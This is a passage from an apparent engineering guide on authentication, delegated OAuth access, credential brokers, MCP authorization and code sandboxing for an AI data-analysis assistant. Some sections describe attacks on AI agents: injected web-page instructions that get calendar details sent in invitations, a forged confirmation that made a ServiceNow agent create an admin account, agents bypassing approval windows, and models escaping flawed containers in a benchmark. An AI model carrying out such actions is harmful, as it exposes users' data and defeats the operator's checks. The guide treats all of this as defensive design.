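NIST treats the user's logins to the identity provider and the assistant as independent, so logging out of the provider doesn't log the user out of the assistant. Someone who logs out of Google on a library computer may leave the assistant open for the next person. The assistant's login can also expire while the provider's is still active. If the user then clicks "log in", the provider confirms their identity without asking for proof. Before a sensitive step such as linking a calendar, the backend should request a fresh login and check the time of authentication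 in the provider's statement.

An agent can keep working for hours after its user has left, using credentials that stay valid after the login ends. A valid token therefore doesn't show that the user is present, so approval for an important action has to come from a current login.

### Passwords and passkeys

An operator that runs its own login must choose how users authenticate. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of 15 characters for a password used alone. The service must reject common and previously leaked passwords, but must not require a mixture of symbols and capitals or force regular changes. It must also limit failed attempts, allow password managers, and store passwords only as salted hashes that are slow to compute, so that a thief who copies the database needs a lot of computation to test each guess.

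Even a long password fails if the user types it into a fake login page. A six-digit code from a phone has the same weakness, because the fake page can collect the code and pass it on within seconds. NIST restricts codes sent over the telephone network, partly because an attacker can have a victim's number moved to another SIM card. It also rules out authenticating by email, although a service may email a code to confirm an address or recover an account. The emailed login links that many small services use therefore do not meet its guidelines.

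A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that the user's device creates for one website. The site stores the public key. At login it sends a random challenge, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The browser offers the passkey only on the domain where the user created it, so a fake page on another domain gets nothing it can use.

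Most consumer passkeys sync between devices through an account with a company such as Apple or Google. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* accepts them at the second of its three assurance levels but not at the highest, which requires a key that can't leave the device. An attacker who takes over the syncing account through its recovery process may get the passkeys too, and some systems let users share them. Passwords are still easier to share and much easier to steal.

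The assistant can accept logins from two or three large identity providers and offer passkeys to everyone else, so the operator doesn't have to store passwords. Account recovery needs as much care as login, because if an emailed link is enough to replace a lost passkey, anyone who controls the mailbox can get into the account.

### Tying every lookup to the verified user

Suppose user 1182 is properly logged in and opens an old chat. The browser requests `/api/sessions/s_7f3a91/messages`. The user changes the last character and requests `/api/sessions/s_7f3a92/messages`, which is someone else's chat. The backend could run either of these database queries:

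- Unsafe: `SELECT text FROM messages WHERE session_id = 's_7f3a92'`
- Safe: `SELECT text FROM messages WHERE session_id = 's_7f3a92' AND user_id = 1182`

The first returns the other person's chat even though the login worked, a fault security engineers call an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). In the second, the number 1182 comes from the login record, so the query finds nothing and the backend replies as if the chat didn't exist.

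The fix is to add one condition, but a developer has to remember it in every query. It is safer to put all database access behind functions that require the verified user, or to use row-level security, a database feature that adds the condition automatically. An agent also has lookups that an ordinary website lacks.

| What the backend looks up | Where the identifier comes from | How another user's data can get in |
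|---|---|---|
| File | The browser or the model's tool call | The Python runner opens any path the model names |
| Memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions | None, because the backend searches by meaning | The search covers everyone's notes and returns the closest match |
| Sandbox | The session's record in the database | The backend gives a sandbox that is still running to the next user |
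| Running request | The browser, when it reconnects or cancels | Anyone with the request identifier can read the output |

Memory is easy to overlook because it has no identifier to tamper with. The backend has to restrict the search to the user's own notes before ranking them. If it ranks everyone's notes first and then removes other people's, the user may get few or no results, and a mistake in the removal step puts a stranger's notes into the model's context.

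A hiring chatbot lacked this kind of check in 2025. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees screened applicants through McHire, where Paradox.ai's chatbot, Olivia, collected contact details and ran personality tests. The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed. They then found a staff login page and got in with "123456" as both username and password, as they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on Carroll's site, ian.sh.

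That made them administrators of a test restaurant with no real applicants. While viewing their own test application, they noticed that the browser fetched it by number, roughly 64,185,742. They lowered the number and saw another applicant's name, email address, phone number and chat history. The reply also included a token for logging in as that applicant.

The missing ownership check was a more serious flaw than the weak password, because anyone with an ordinary McHire account could have exploited it, including the owner of a single restaurant. News reports, including one by Krebs on Security (2025), mostly blamed the password, though. The researchers said that more than 64 million applicants' records could have been read, but McDonald's said that the researchers viewed only five, according to Communications of the ACM. Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of the report and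 confirmed the full fix the next evening.

The records were easy to collect because they were numbered consecutively, so Carroll and Curry could find another applicant by counting down. Long random identifiers would have prevented this, but identifiers also end up in logs, shared links and screenshots, so the service would still need the ownership check.

### Data that comes back for the wrong user

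A backend can request one user's record and receive another's. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a fast temporary store for user data. The servers shared a pool of connections, each of which worked like a queue. A server sent a request over a connection, read the reply, and returned the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and was returned for the next request sent over it.

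Usually the leftover reply was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted another user's data as valid. A change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that day caused far more request cancellations than usual. OpenAI found that the bug might have exposed payment details, though never full card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window. It believed that extremely few people had their details seen by someone else.

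OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who asked for it. The assistant should add the same check by storing the owner's identifier in every cached item and comparing it with the login record when it retrieves the item. A stop button makes cancellations routine, so the operator should also discard any connection on which a request was interrupted.

### Identities that another program vouches for

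Many agents also accept messages from chat applications such as Slack, where the user never sees the agent's login page. The chat application sends the user's identity to the backend, and the backend's developers have to decide how far to trust it. ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use for IT support and staff records, got this wrong, and the resulting flaw is known as CVE-2025-12420.

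In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw in how ServiceNow's chatbot authenticated users. Outside programs could send messages to the chatbot if they presented a secret and named the user they were speaking for. ServiceNow had shipped its new connections for AI agents with the same secret for every customer, and those connections accepted an email address as sufficient proof of the user's identity. An outsider who learned the secret could therefore send messages as any employee whose address they knew. Single sign-on and second factors did not prevent this because the outsider never went through the login page.

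Impersonation alone had limited use, because the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. The AI agents made impersonation a serious problem. One example agent, which every customer with the application received, could create records in any table. Costello, posing as an administrator, told it to create a new user with full administrative rights.

The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but that didn't help. Costello couldn't see the questions, so he waited about ten seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. The confirmation arrived through the same channel as the forged request, so it was no better evidence of the sender's identity. An approval is useful only if it requires separate proof of identity, such as a button click on a page where the user has logged in.

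ServiceNow changed the secrets and removed the agent within a week of the report, and disclosed the flaw publicly in January 2026. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. If the assistant's operator adds a Slack version, each user should link their Slack account once by logging in to the assistant in the normal way. The backend can then store the link between the two accounts' permanent identifiers and ignore email addresses.

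### Letting people in without an account

The assistant requires a free account, but its operator may want visitors to try it before signing up. An anonymous visitor still needs an identity inside the system, so the backend creates a temporary user record and sends the browser a cookie that points to it. The backend applies the same ownership checks to the visitor's files and chats as it does to a registered user's.

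If the visitor later signs up, the backend can move the files to the new account but must issue a new cookie. Otherwise an attacker could plant a known anonymous cookie in someone's browser, wait for that person to log in, and use the same cookie to access their account.

The ways of admitting newcomers differ in whom they inconvenience and how attackers evade them.

| Way in | Cost to honest users | How attackers get round it |
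|---|---|---|
| No anonymous use | They must register before they know whether the assistant is useful | They register false accounts |
| Small free allowance | Little, though people on one office or mobile network may have to share it | They discard cookies and switch network addresses |
| Bot check | A short delay, and sometimes a puzzle that people with disabilities can't complete | They pay people or use AI models to pass it |
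| Verified email | A minute's work and the loss of some privacy | They create addresses in bulk |
| Verified phone | More loss of privacy, and exclusion for people without mobile service | They rent numbers |
| Payment | Money, and exclusion for people without a card | They use stolen cards |

Stricter checks make a false identity harder to get, but not impossible. They also turn away some honest people, so the operator should measure how many visitors give up at each step. Limits per phone should leave room for families who share one. NIST advises public services to let several people register the same device, but allows a cap on the number of accounts per device to prevent large-scale fraud.

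Prepayment is the only method in the table that brings in money to cover usage. But if a customer pays with a stolen card, the operator may have to refund the charge weeks after paying the model provider, so new paying customers should start with a low limit.

The operator can also limit what an anonymous visitor can take. A recorded session on sample data costs nothing per view and shows most of what the assistant does. If visitors can ask their own questions, the operator can turn off the calendar and the web fetcher, which they don't need, and stop the Python runner after a few seconds. The time limit makes the runner nearly useless for mining cryptocurrency.

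### What false identities cost

A daily allowance of $0.05 of model use per anonymous visitor seems too small to be worth stealing. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, it doesn't quite cover one call with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. On a model at a tenth of the price, with caching, it covers two questions like the one about holiday sales.

If each identity can spend up to $0.05 a day, an attacker with 10,000 false identities can spend $500 a day, or $15,000 in thirty days. Checking each identity's spending won't catch the attack, because none exceeds its limit. Spread over a day, the false identities amount to about seven new visitors a minute, which an operator could easily mistake for traffic from favorable press coverage.

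The operator therefore also needs a cap on total anonymous use. With *N* identities, an allowance of *a* each and a shared cap *C*, the operator can lose at most the smaller of *N* × *a* and *C* in a day. If 400 genuine visitors come on a normal day, they use at most $20, so a cap of $40 leaves room for a busy day. The same attack then costs the operator $40 instead of $500, if the backend checks the cap before each call, as the section on counting usage explains.

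An attacker with 800 false identities can use up the shared cap and shut out everyone else. With an additional hourly cap of $3, exhausting the day's $40 would take more than thirteen hours. When the anonymous budget runs low, the backend can start requiring a bot check or an account. Registered users need a separate budget so that an attack on the free trial can't lock them out.

Attackers who resell access will stop if a false identity costs more than its allowance is worth. Operators can easily misjudge this when the allowance renews daily, because the attacker pays for verification only once. If verifying a false phone number cost $0.20, an attacker would lose money on a single $0.05 allowance. With a daily allowance of the same size, the attacker would recover the cost in four days and have collected $1.50 after thirty. A one-time trial is therefore much safer than a daily allowance,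 although neither will deter someone who only wants to run up the operator's bill.

The same arithmetic applies to the assistant's free accounts, which require only an email address. An ordinary user asks one question in each of three sessions a day, which costs about 72 cents with caching. Ten thousand fake accounts with the same usage would cost $7,200 a day, five times the assistant's normal model bill, so free accounts need a shared cap too.

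## Letting a tool act for the user

To check whether a user is free on Thursday, the assistant's calendar tool has to prove to an outside calendar service that it has permission to read that user's calendar. The operator can arrange this in three ways.

An assistant that needs access to users' calendars can open one service account at the calendar service and have each user share their calendar with that account. It can forward the token the user got by logging in to the assistant to the calendar service. Or it can ask each user to authorize it for a few actions on that one service, and receive a delegated token that works for nothing else.

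Suppose 500 users have linked a calendar, and one of them asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions.

| Design | Whose calendars the instructions could reach | What the assistant could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | All 500, if the backend misses one check | Anything the account may do, often both reading and editing |
| Forwarded login token | One user's | Anything the user may do, at every service that accepts the token |
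| Read-only delegated token | One user's | Read events |

The service account turns the assistant into a confused deputy, because it holds authority from 500 people and only the backend's own checks keep one person's access separate from another's. The calendar service also logs every action under the same account. This design suits only data that belongs to the operator, such as a shared list of public holidays.

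Forwarding the login token limits the damage to one user, but every tool that receives the token can use it elsewhere. A dishonest tool developer could present it to the assistant's backend and read that user's chats.

The delegated token is the best of these designs, but it still allows the calendar theft described earlier, because that attack needs only read access. Some calendar services offer a free/busy permission, which shows when the user is busy but not event titles or guests. That is enough to answer the question about Thursday. Permission to edit events creates a new leak, because the model can put the details of one meeting in an invitation to the attacker's address. The calendar service then sends the data out, so the backend's controls on the web fetcher don't prevent the leak. The assistant should start with free/busy access and ask for more only when a user first wants to create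 an event.

### Linking a calendar with OAuth

A user links a calendar through OAuth, with the same redirects, one-time code and hashed secret as in the login. This time the user also grants access to the calendar.

1. The user clicks "link calendar". The backend asks for a fresh login, then sends the browser to the calendar service's authorization server, which issues its tokens. The address includes the assistant's identifier, the scope (the permissions it wants) and a random `state` value that the backend has stored with the login record.
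2. The user logs in to the calendar service and sees a consent page with the assistant's name and the permissions.
3. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back with a code and the `state` value.
4. The backend compares the `state` value with the stored one and redeems the code as in the login. It receives an access token and often a refresh token.
5. The calendar tool attaches the access token to its requests. When the token expires, often after an hour, the backend uses the refresh token to get another without involving the user.

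Without the `state` check, an attacker could start linking their own calendar, stop before step 4 and send the final address to a victim. The victim's browser would complete the process, and the assistant would then write the victim's meetings into the attacker's calendar.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this flow whenever a user delegates access to an agent. It also recommends that the agent identify itself in step 4 with a short-lived credential instead of a permanent secret. If the calendar service supports only a permanent secret, the operator has to protect it as carefully as the provider key. The refresh tokens need the same care, because each can be used to get new access tokens for months.

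### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

The calendar tool may be a separate service run by another team. Each request to it must identify the user, but the backend shouldn't do this by passing along the user's login token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to exchange one token for another and is now the internet standard RFC 8693.

The backend sends the operator's authorization server a subject token, which identifies the user, and an actor token, which identifies the assistant. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs. The authorization server checks both tokens, decides whether this agent may act for this user, and returns a new token. For the question about Thursday, the new token might contain these fields:

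| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | `"user-1182"` | The user whose authority the request uses |
| `act` (actor) | `{"sub": "data-assistant"}` | The program using that authority |
| `aud` (audience) | `"https://calendar-tool.example"` | The only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `"freebusy.read"` | The permitted action |
| `exp` (expiry) | `1796133900` | 14:05 UTC on 1 December 2026, five minutes after issue |

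Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the token identifies both the user and the program. If the backend sends no actor token, it can get only an impersonation token, which has no `act` field. The calendar tool would then receive a request from user 1182 with nothing to show that a program had sent it.

Delegation lets the tool apply stricter rules to agents than to users, such as allowing users to delete events but not the assistant. It also produces a more useful log. But the `act` field doesn't reduce the token's permissions. Unless the tool applies such rules, an attacker can do as much with a broad delegation token as with an equally broad impersonation token.

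A request can name several services and scopes, and it covers every combination of them. A backend that needs to read files and write events might request `read` and `write` at both the file store and the calendar tool. If the authorization server granted this, the token would also let the backend overwrite files. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

An outside calendar service won't normally accept a token from the operator's authorization server. The exchanged token therefore works only for the call to the calendar tool, which then calls the service with the access token that the user granted through OAuth. If the calendar code runs inside the backend, the operator can skip the token exchange.

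### Keeping tokens away from the model

A credential broker is a small service that stores users' tokens and makes the calls to outside services itself. Suppose the user asks the assistant to invite a colleague, Priya, to a meeting on Thursday. The model outputs a tool call with the action `create_event`, a title, a time and Priya's address, but no token or user number. The backend checks the call, takes the user's identity from the login record and passes the request to the broker.

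The broker finds the user's calendar connection, gets a fresh access token if it needs one, builds the request and sends it with the token attached. It returns only the fields the model needs, because a full reply or error message might contain the token. The backend can use an exchanged token to prove to the broker which user the request is for, so the broker doesn't have to rely on a user number alone.

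Kasselman and colleagues' draft makes it an absolute requirement that the model have no access to credentials. The Python runner shouldn't have them either. If its code has to call an outside service, a proxy can add the credential to the request after it leaves the sandbox.

The broker should accept only a fixed list of actions and construct each address itself, so that nobody can redirect a token to their own server, as they could with LiteLLM's provider keys. An intruder who controls the backend can't copy the tokens but can ask the broker to use them, so the broker needs its own limits. For example, if users have linked 500 calendars, the broker could stop and alert the operator when it receives requests for 100 of them within a minute.

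### What MCP requires

The operator can connect to another company's calendar tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead of writing one. The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were by then downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. In MCP's terms, the assistant's backend contains the client and the tool is the server.

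Authorization is still optional under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), so the operator has to check how each server authenticates its callers before letting users connect to it. Developers who support authorization over HTTP should follow the specification, while a server that runs as a local program gets its credentials from its environment. The table gives the main rules for developers who support authorization, taken from *Authorization* and the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

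| Rule | Strength | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The client names the intended server in a `resource` field when it asks for authorization and for a token | Must | Tokens that work at several services |
| The server rejects tokens meant for any other service | Must | Reuse of a token stolen elsewhere |
| The server never passes the client's token on, and uses a separate one for any service it calls | Must | Tools spreading users' tokens |
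| The client uses a hashed secret (PKCE) and refuses authorization servers that don't advertise support for it | Must | Use of an intercepted code |
| The client asks only for the scopes it needs | Should | Needless damage from an injected instruction |
| Access tokens are short-lived | Should | Long use of a leaked token |

The ban on passing tokens through protects the calendar service as well as the user. If that service accepted tokens meant for the MCP server, someone who stole one could call the calendar directly and avoid the server's rate limits and checks. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the calendar's log might show requests as coming from the wrong program, making an incident harder to investigate.

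Some developers break this rule because following it is a lot of work. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue on GitLab about one such server, includes the objection that backend services rarely support delegation. Passing the user's token along works with any OAuth service and lets the service record which user did what. The objection is a good one against requiring token exchange, which needs an authorization server that supports it. It is weaker against the MCP rule, because the MCP server can send the user through the backend service's ordinary OAuth consent page and store the resulting token. The user then has to consent twice, and the MCP server has more secrets to protect.

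A newer protection against malicious authorization servers is still incomplete. Such a server may try to trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. To prevent this, the client records which authorization server it chose and compares that with the `iss` value in the reply. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers include `iss`, and if one neither sends nor advertises it, the client is allowed to proceed. The specification's maintainers expect to require `iss` in a later version.

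MCP also lets a client ask for more access during a task. If a token lacks a permission, the server should reply with a list of the scopes the operation needs, and the client asks the user to approve those along with the scopes it requested earlier. This preserves earlier permissions, but a connection that starts as read-only can gain permissions and never lose them. OAuth lets a client request a narrower access token when it refreshes, so the broker can normally use a read-only token and request an editing token only for an approved change.

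### Approving a particular action

A user who gave the assistant permission in March to edit events has not agreed to every invitation it might send in December. A web page may also have prompted the invitation to Priya, so the assistant should ask before sending it. The user has to answer on a page that requires a current login, as the ServiceNow attack showed.

MCP tools can carry a hint that they are destructive, which a client may use to decide when to ask the user for approval. The security company AuthZed warns that these hints don't enforce anything, and that a compromised agent can bypass the approval window and send the request directly. The broker should therefore keep its own list of actions that need approval and refuse any that the user hasn't approved.

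For the invitation, the broker stores the parameters and shows them on an approval page. They must be complete by then, with "Thursday at two" converted to a date, time and time zone. If the guest is a mailing list, the page should show how many people are on it. When the user clicks "approve", the broker saves a record containing the user, the session, the action, a hash of all the parameters and an expiry time five minutes later.

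Just before contacting the calendar service, the broker hashes the parameters it is about to send and compares the result with the record. If even one character of Priya's address has changed, the hashes differ and the broker refuses the request. The same database operation that checks the record also marks it as used, so two simultaneous requests can't share one approval. If the calendar service doesn't reply, the broker should check whether the event exists before trying again, or Priya may get two invitations.

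Kasselman and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their draft, a click in the agent's own interface is never enough, and the agent has to turn it into a grant from the authorization server. They suggest a protocol called CIBA, which can send an approval request to the user's phone, but concede that it doesn't fit confirmations that arise partway through a task, which is when the assistant needs them.

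The broker's check provides much of the same protection, since the agent loop can't skip it. But the calendar service checks only that the assistant may edit events, so anyone who stole the editing token from the broker could send invitations without approval. Transaction tokens, another draft standard that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, let services reject a request if its details have changed. They work mostly among services in one organisation, so they wouldn't protect the outside calendar.

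The assistant can't ask for approval of every action, because people stop reading prompts they see too often. The sales question takes six model calls and so about five tool calls. If each tool call needed approval, a user with three sessions a day would see 15 prompts, almost all for harmless steps. If the assistant asked only before inviting other people, deleting events or sharing the calendar, and this happened in one session in twenty, the average user would see a prompt about once a week.

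An attacker may also make the model request the same invitation repeatedly in the hope that the user eventually approves it. The broker could allow three prompts per session and block an action for the rest of the session once the user refuses it. Someone with twenty invitations to send can approve them on one page that lists every recipient. These limits are starting points, and the operator should watch how people respond. If nearly everyone approves within a second, they probably aren't reading the page.

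### Withdrawing access

A user who unlinks a calendar expects the assistant to lose access at once. The broker should first mark the connection as closed in its own records, so that it refuses further calls, including those from tasks still running. It should then cancel pending approvals, send the calendar service a request to revoke the refresh token, and delete its own copy. Users can also withdraw access through the calendar service's settings, and the assistant may not detect this until a request fails.

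A stolen access token may keep working after revocation because many services check only its signature and expiry time. A one-hour token can therefore remain usable for up to an hour. A service can instead check with the authorization server that the token is still valid, which is called introspection, but this normally adds a network request to each call.

Token exchange can lengthen the delay. Jones and colleagues leave the new token independent of the old one, so revoking the old token doesn't automatically revoke the new one. Suppose each token lasts an hour. The user withdraws access just after the authorization server issues the first token, and a thief exchanges that token in its last minute. If the server doesn't check for revocation, the thief has access for almost two hours, and longer if the second token can be exchanged too. The operator's authorization server should check for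 revocation before every exchange and never let the new token outlast the old one.

Services can also subscribe to security notices through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, such as notices that a login has ended or that someone may have stolen a token. Kasselman and colleagues require services to stop using cached permissions after such a notice. They also require a tamper-evident log of the agent, the user, the action, the decision and a request identifier, which lets the operator list what the assistant did between a token's theft and its revocation. Events the assistant has already read stay in its message history, so the unlink page should offer to delete those chats.

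### Whether agents need new standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes OAuth and many other internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports one count of more than 70 individual drafts before the OAuth working group. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record George Fletcher telling the group in June that there was too much for one person to read.

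Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, argue that existing standards are mostly enough. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and combine OAuth with established ways of identifying workloads. They also argue that engineers who design new protocols for agents often reinvent existing mechanisms and produce systems that can't work together.

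By September the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which is still a draft. The IETF's minutes of the group's July meeting list several supporters, including one from OpenAI. One participant objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that all agents are workloads. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts the framework for platforms that host many agents for each customer.

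*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension to OAuth for cases where one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third. An authorization server can already list these agents by nesting `act` fields, but the list doesn't include the limits each agent set. The server also writes the list by itself, without proof that an agent agreed to pass on its authority. The draft adds a signed record for each step, forbids any step from widening the permissions, and lets the server pause to ask for the user's consent.

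*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate protocol. Hardt edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, under which a program gets a different identifier from each service it registers with. That works when developers know in advance which services their software will call, but Hardt argues that this isn't the case for agents. AAuth gives every agent its own signing key and an identifier that any service can verify without prior registration. It has no delegation-chain field, so people who want new mechanisms disagree about which ones to add.

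The two sides are closer than this suggests. Aaron Parecki of Okta is an author of both the Kasselman draft and the delegation-chain draft. MCP has also made registration less of a problem while staying within OAuth, by letting a client use a web address as its identifier and publish its details there. But existing standards leave gaps even for simple cases. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that they don't define a consistent way to use the `act` field across token types, so two services may represent the same delegation differently.

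Existing OAuth is enough for the assistant, which is one agent calling one calendar for one user, and the broker can add approval for individual actions. The case for new mechanisms is stronger when agents pass work between companies, because the last service in the chain can't check what the user originally allowed. But a signed chain or an agent's own key can only prove which programs handled a request, so every signature would still be valid if a web page had induced the assistant to send the invitation.

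## Isolating the code that tools run

Unlike the calendar tool, which is limited to a few fixed actions, the Python runner executes whatever program the model writes. Any tool that runs arbitrary code needs a strong sandbox, so the operator should first determine which tools need to run it.

### Whether a tool needs to run arbitrary code

Suppose the assistant had a `weekly_totals` function that takes a file identifier and two column names. The backend can check that the file belongs to the session and that the columns exist, then run code that the operator's programmers wrote. An attacker who chose all three arguments might get a useless total but couldn't start a cryptocurrency miner. The attacker could still use a malformed spreadsheet to exploit a bug in the code that reads it, so the function should run in a sandbox too, but that sandbox can be much more restrictive.

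Some developers instead give the model a shell, which runs typed commands, and block a list of dangerous ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A developer who relies on a blocklist has to anticipate every way of writing a harmful command. This isn't necessary with a narrow function, because it permits only what its author planned.

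The assistant needs Python because people ask too many different things about their spreadsheets for a fixed set of functions to handle. But a dozen functions for totals, filters and simple charts might answer the most common questions, and the operator could limit anonymous visitors to those.

### One system call through four boundaries

To read a disk or use a network, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. The kernel has full control of the machine, so a bug in how it handles a call can give the calling program the same control. The four common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in which software handles these calls, such as the one the model's program makes to open `sales.csv`.

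In a container, a program's call to open a file goes straight to the kernel of the host, the machine that runs the sandboxes. Linux gives each container its own view of files, processes and the network, and a filter rejects calls the operator has forbidden. If the filter allows the call, the host's kernel finds the file in the container's view and opens it. Docker, the most widely used container software, blocks some risky calls by default but permits hundreds of others, according to nicolas-dorriere.fr's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*.

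gVisor, which Google developed, adds a program called the Sentry that does the work of a kernel for one sandbox. The Sentry intercepts the call and never passes it on. It asks a helper process for the file, and the helper returns an open file that the Sentry can read. Some calls never involve the host at all. When a program asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in the Sentry's own table. The field guide reports one configuration in which the Sentry itself could make only 53 kinds of call to the host, or 68 with networking.

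A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. When a program inside it reads a file, the call goes to this guest kernel, which looks for the file on a virtual disk. If the data isn't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests a disk block, and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor reads that block from an ordinary file. The host's kernel handles this block read and never receives the original call.

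WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a program called a runtime executes. Code in this format cannot make system calls. It can only call functions that the operator supplies, such as one that opens files in a single directory. When the code calls that function to open `sales.csv`, the runtime checks that the file is in the directory and then makes its own system call to the host.

| Boundary | What tenants on one host share | What a flaw could expose | What it can't run |
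|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, which handles their calls directly | The host and every tenant on it | Little, apart from programs that need calls the filter blocks |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, which handles only the Sentry's calls | One sandbox, unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the host's kernel or its restrictions on the Sentry | Programs that use Linux features the Sentry lacks |
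| MicroVM | The host's kernel and its virtualization code | One guest if the flaw is in the guest kernel, or the host if it is in the virtualization code | Programs that need a device the microVM doesn't provide |
| WebAssembly | The host's kernel, and the runtime process if it serves several tenants | Everything the runtime process can access | Ordinary Linux programs, unless someone compiles them for WebAssembly |

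All four also share the host's processor. WebAssembly suits `weekly_totals` well because that function needs one file and no other programs. It suits the Python runner less well because, although Python and the data-analysis library pandas run in WebAssembly, packages with parts written in C need special builds, and programs that start other programs usually fail.

gVisor's compatibility is easier to judge, because engineers at Tencent measured it. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding tasks in both gVisor and ordinary containers. At first 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in containers. The engineers then added missing calls and system files and fixed several bugs, after which gVisor's rate was 86.91%. One of those bugs had kept a processor core 96.6% busy in every affected sandbox while doing nothing useful.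 gVisor's slower system calls also exposed timing bugs in some programs, although at least one of these programs failed often in ordinary containers too. The assistant's operator should run a few hundred typical analyses both ways before switching.

### Start time and memory

*Firecracker*, the 2020 paper on Amazon Web Services' (AWS) microVM software of the same name, reports a start time of under 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of under 5 MB. The Linux news site LWN points out that the overhead figure excludes the memory the guest itself uses. AWS set the default guest memory at 128 MiB, so a microVM uses far more than 5 MB in practice.

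A container can start in a second or two if the machine already has its files. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured about 50 MB of memory for each idle container and 200 MB at peak. Tan and colleagues say that gVisor starts faster and uses fewer resources than microVMs, but give no figures. WebAssembly's startup time and memory use depend heavily on how much of Python the runtime has to load, so the operator should measure them with the packages the assistant uses.

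For data analysis, loading packages usually takes longer than creating the isolation boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three Python packages on a machine that had none of its files. Startup took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. With the files already on disk, importing one package took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds, or 1.00 to 2.80 seconds if Python had compiled it in advance.

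A snapshot, which is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds because the package was already loaded. Sivaraman and colleagues fitted a line to the restore times of 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 400 MB snapshot would take about 1.6 seconds. One small snapshot with the common packages is therefore better than one with everything. These were snapshots of containers, so the times don't include restoring a guest kernel.

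AWS sells microVMs that start from snapshots. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes the launch as near-instant, while *what you need to know about lambda microvms* (2026), a practitioner's guide, says it takes seconds. Either launch time is tolerable when a question takes a minute to answer.

### When a hardened container is enough

Operators harden a container by removing its privileges, tightening its system call filter and making its system files read-only. Few people object to using a hardened container for code that the operator's own staff wrote and reviewed, but there is less agreement about using one for code from strangers.

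The field guide argues that hardening cannot make a container sufficient for hostile code, because the system calls that are still allowed run in the shared kernel. AWS says only that containers need "significant custom hardening" for untrusted code, which implies that enough work could make them safe. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

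*Sandlock* (2026) argues for lighter isolation because setting up a container or a microVM can take more work than a 50-millisecond Python call justifies. It instead restricts an ordinary process with Linux's own controls, and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. This could greatly help an agent that makes thousands of short calls, but for the assistant, saving a third of a second isn't worth letting strangers' code call the host's kernel directly.

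In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested models on SandboxEscapeBench, a set of containers with known weaknesses deliberately planted in them. The strongest models could escape at least once in every task. An operator therefore can't count on a configuration mistake going unnoticed, though the result doesn't show that a patched and correctly configured container would fail.

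There is little direct evidence on which of the stronger boundaries is best. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on the same benchmark. The argument for a separate kernel therefore rests mostly on how many flaws an attacker would need to exploit. It is a good argument when anyone with an email address can run code.

The assistant should use gVisor or a microVM for each session. A hardened container would be reasonable if only the operator's staff could use the assistant, or if each customer had its own virtual machine and the code inside could reach only that customer's data.

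Large operators have made different choices. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container for each session. Piao, Min and colleagues (2025) describe in *AgentBay* how Alibaba Cloud gives each session a virtual machine. A smaller operator's choice may depend on cost. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it works inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while microVMs generally need a whole physical server. An operator that rents microVMs from a cloud company doesn't need its own physical server.

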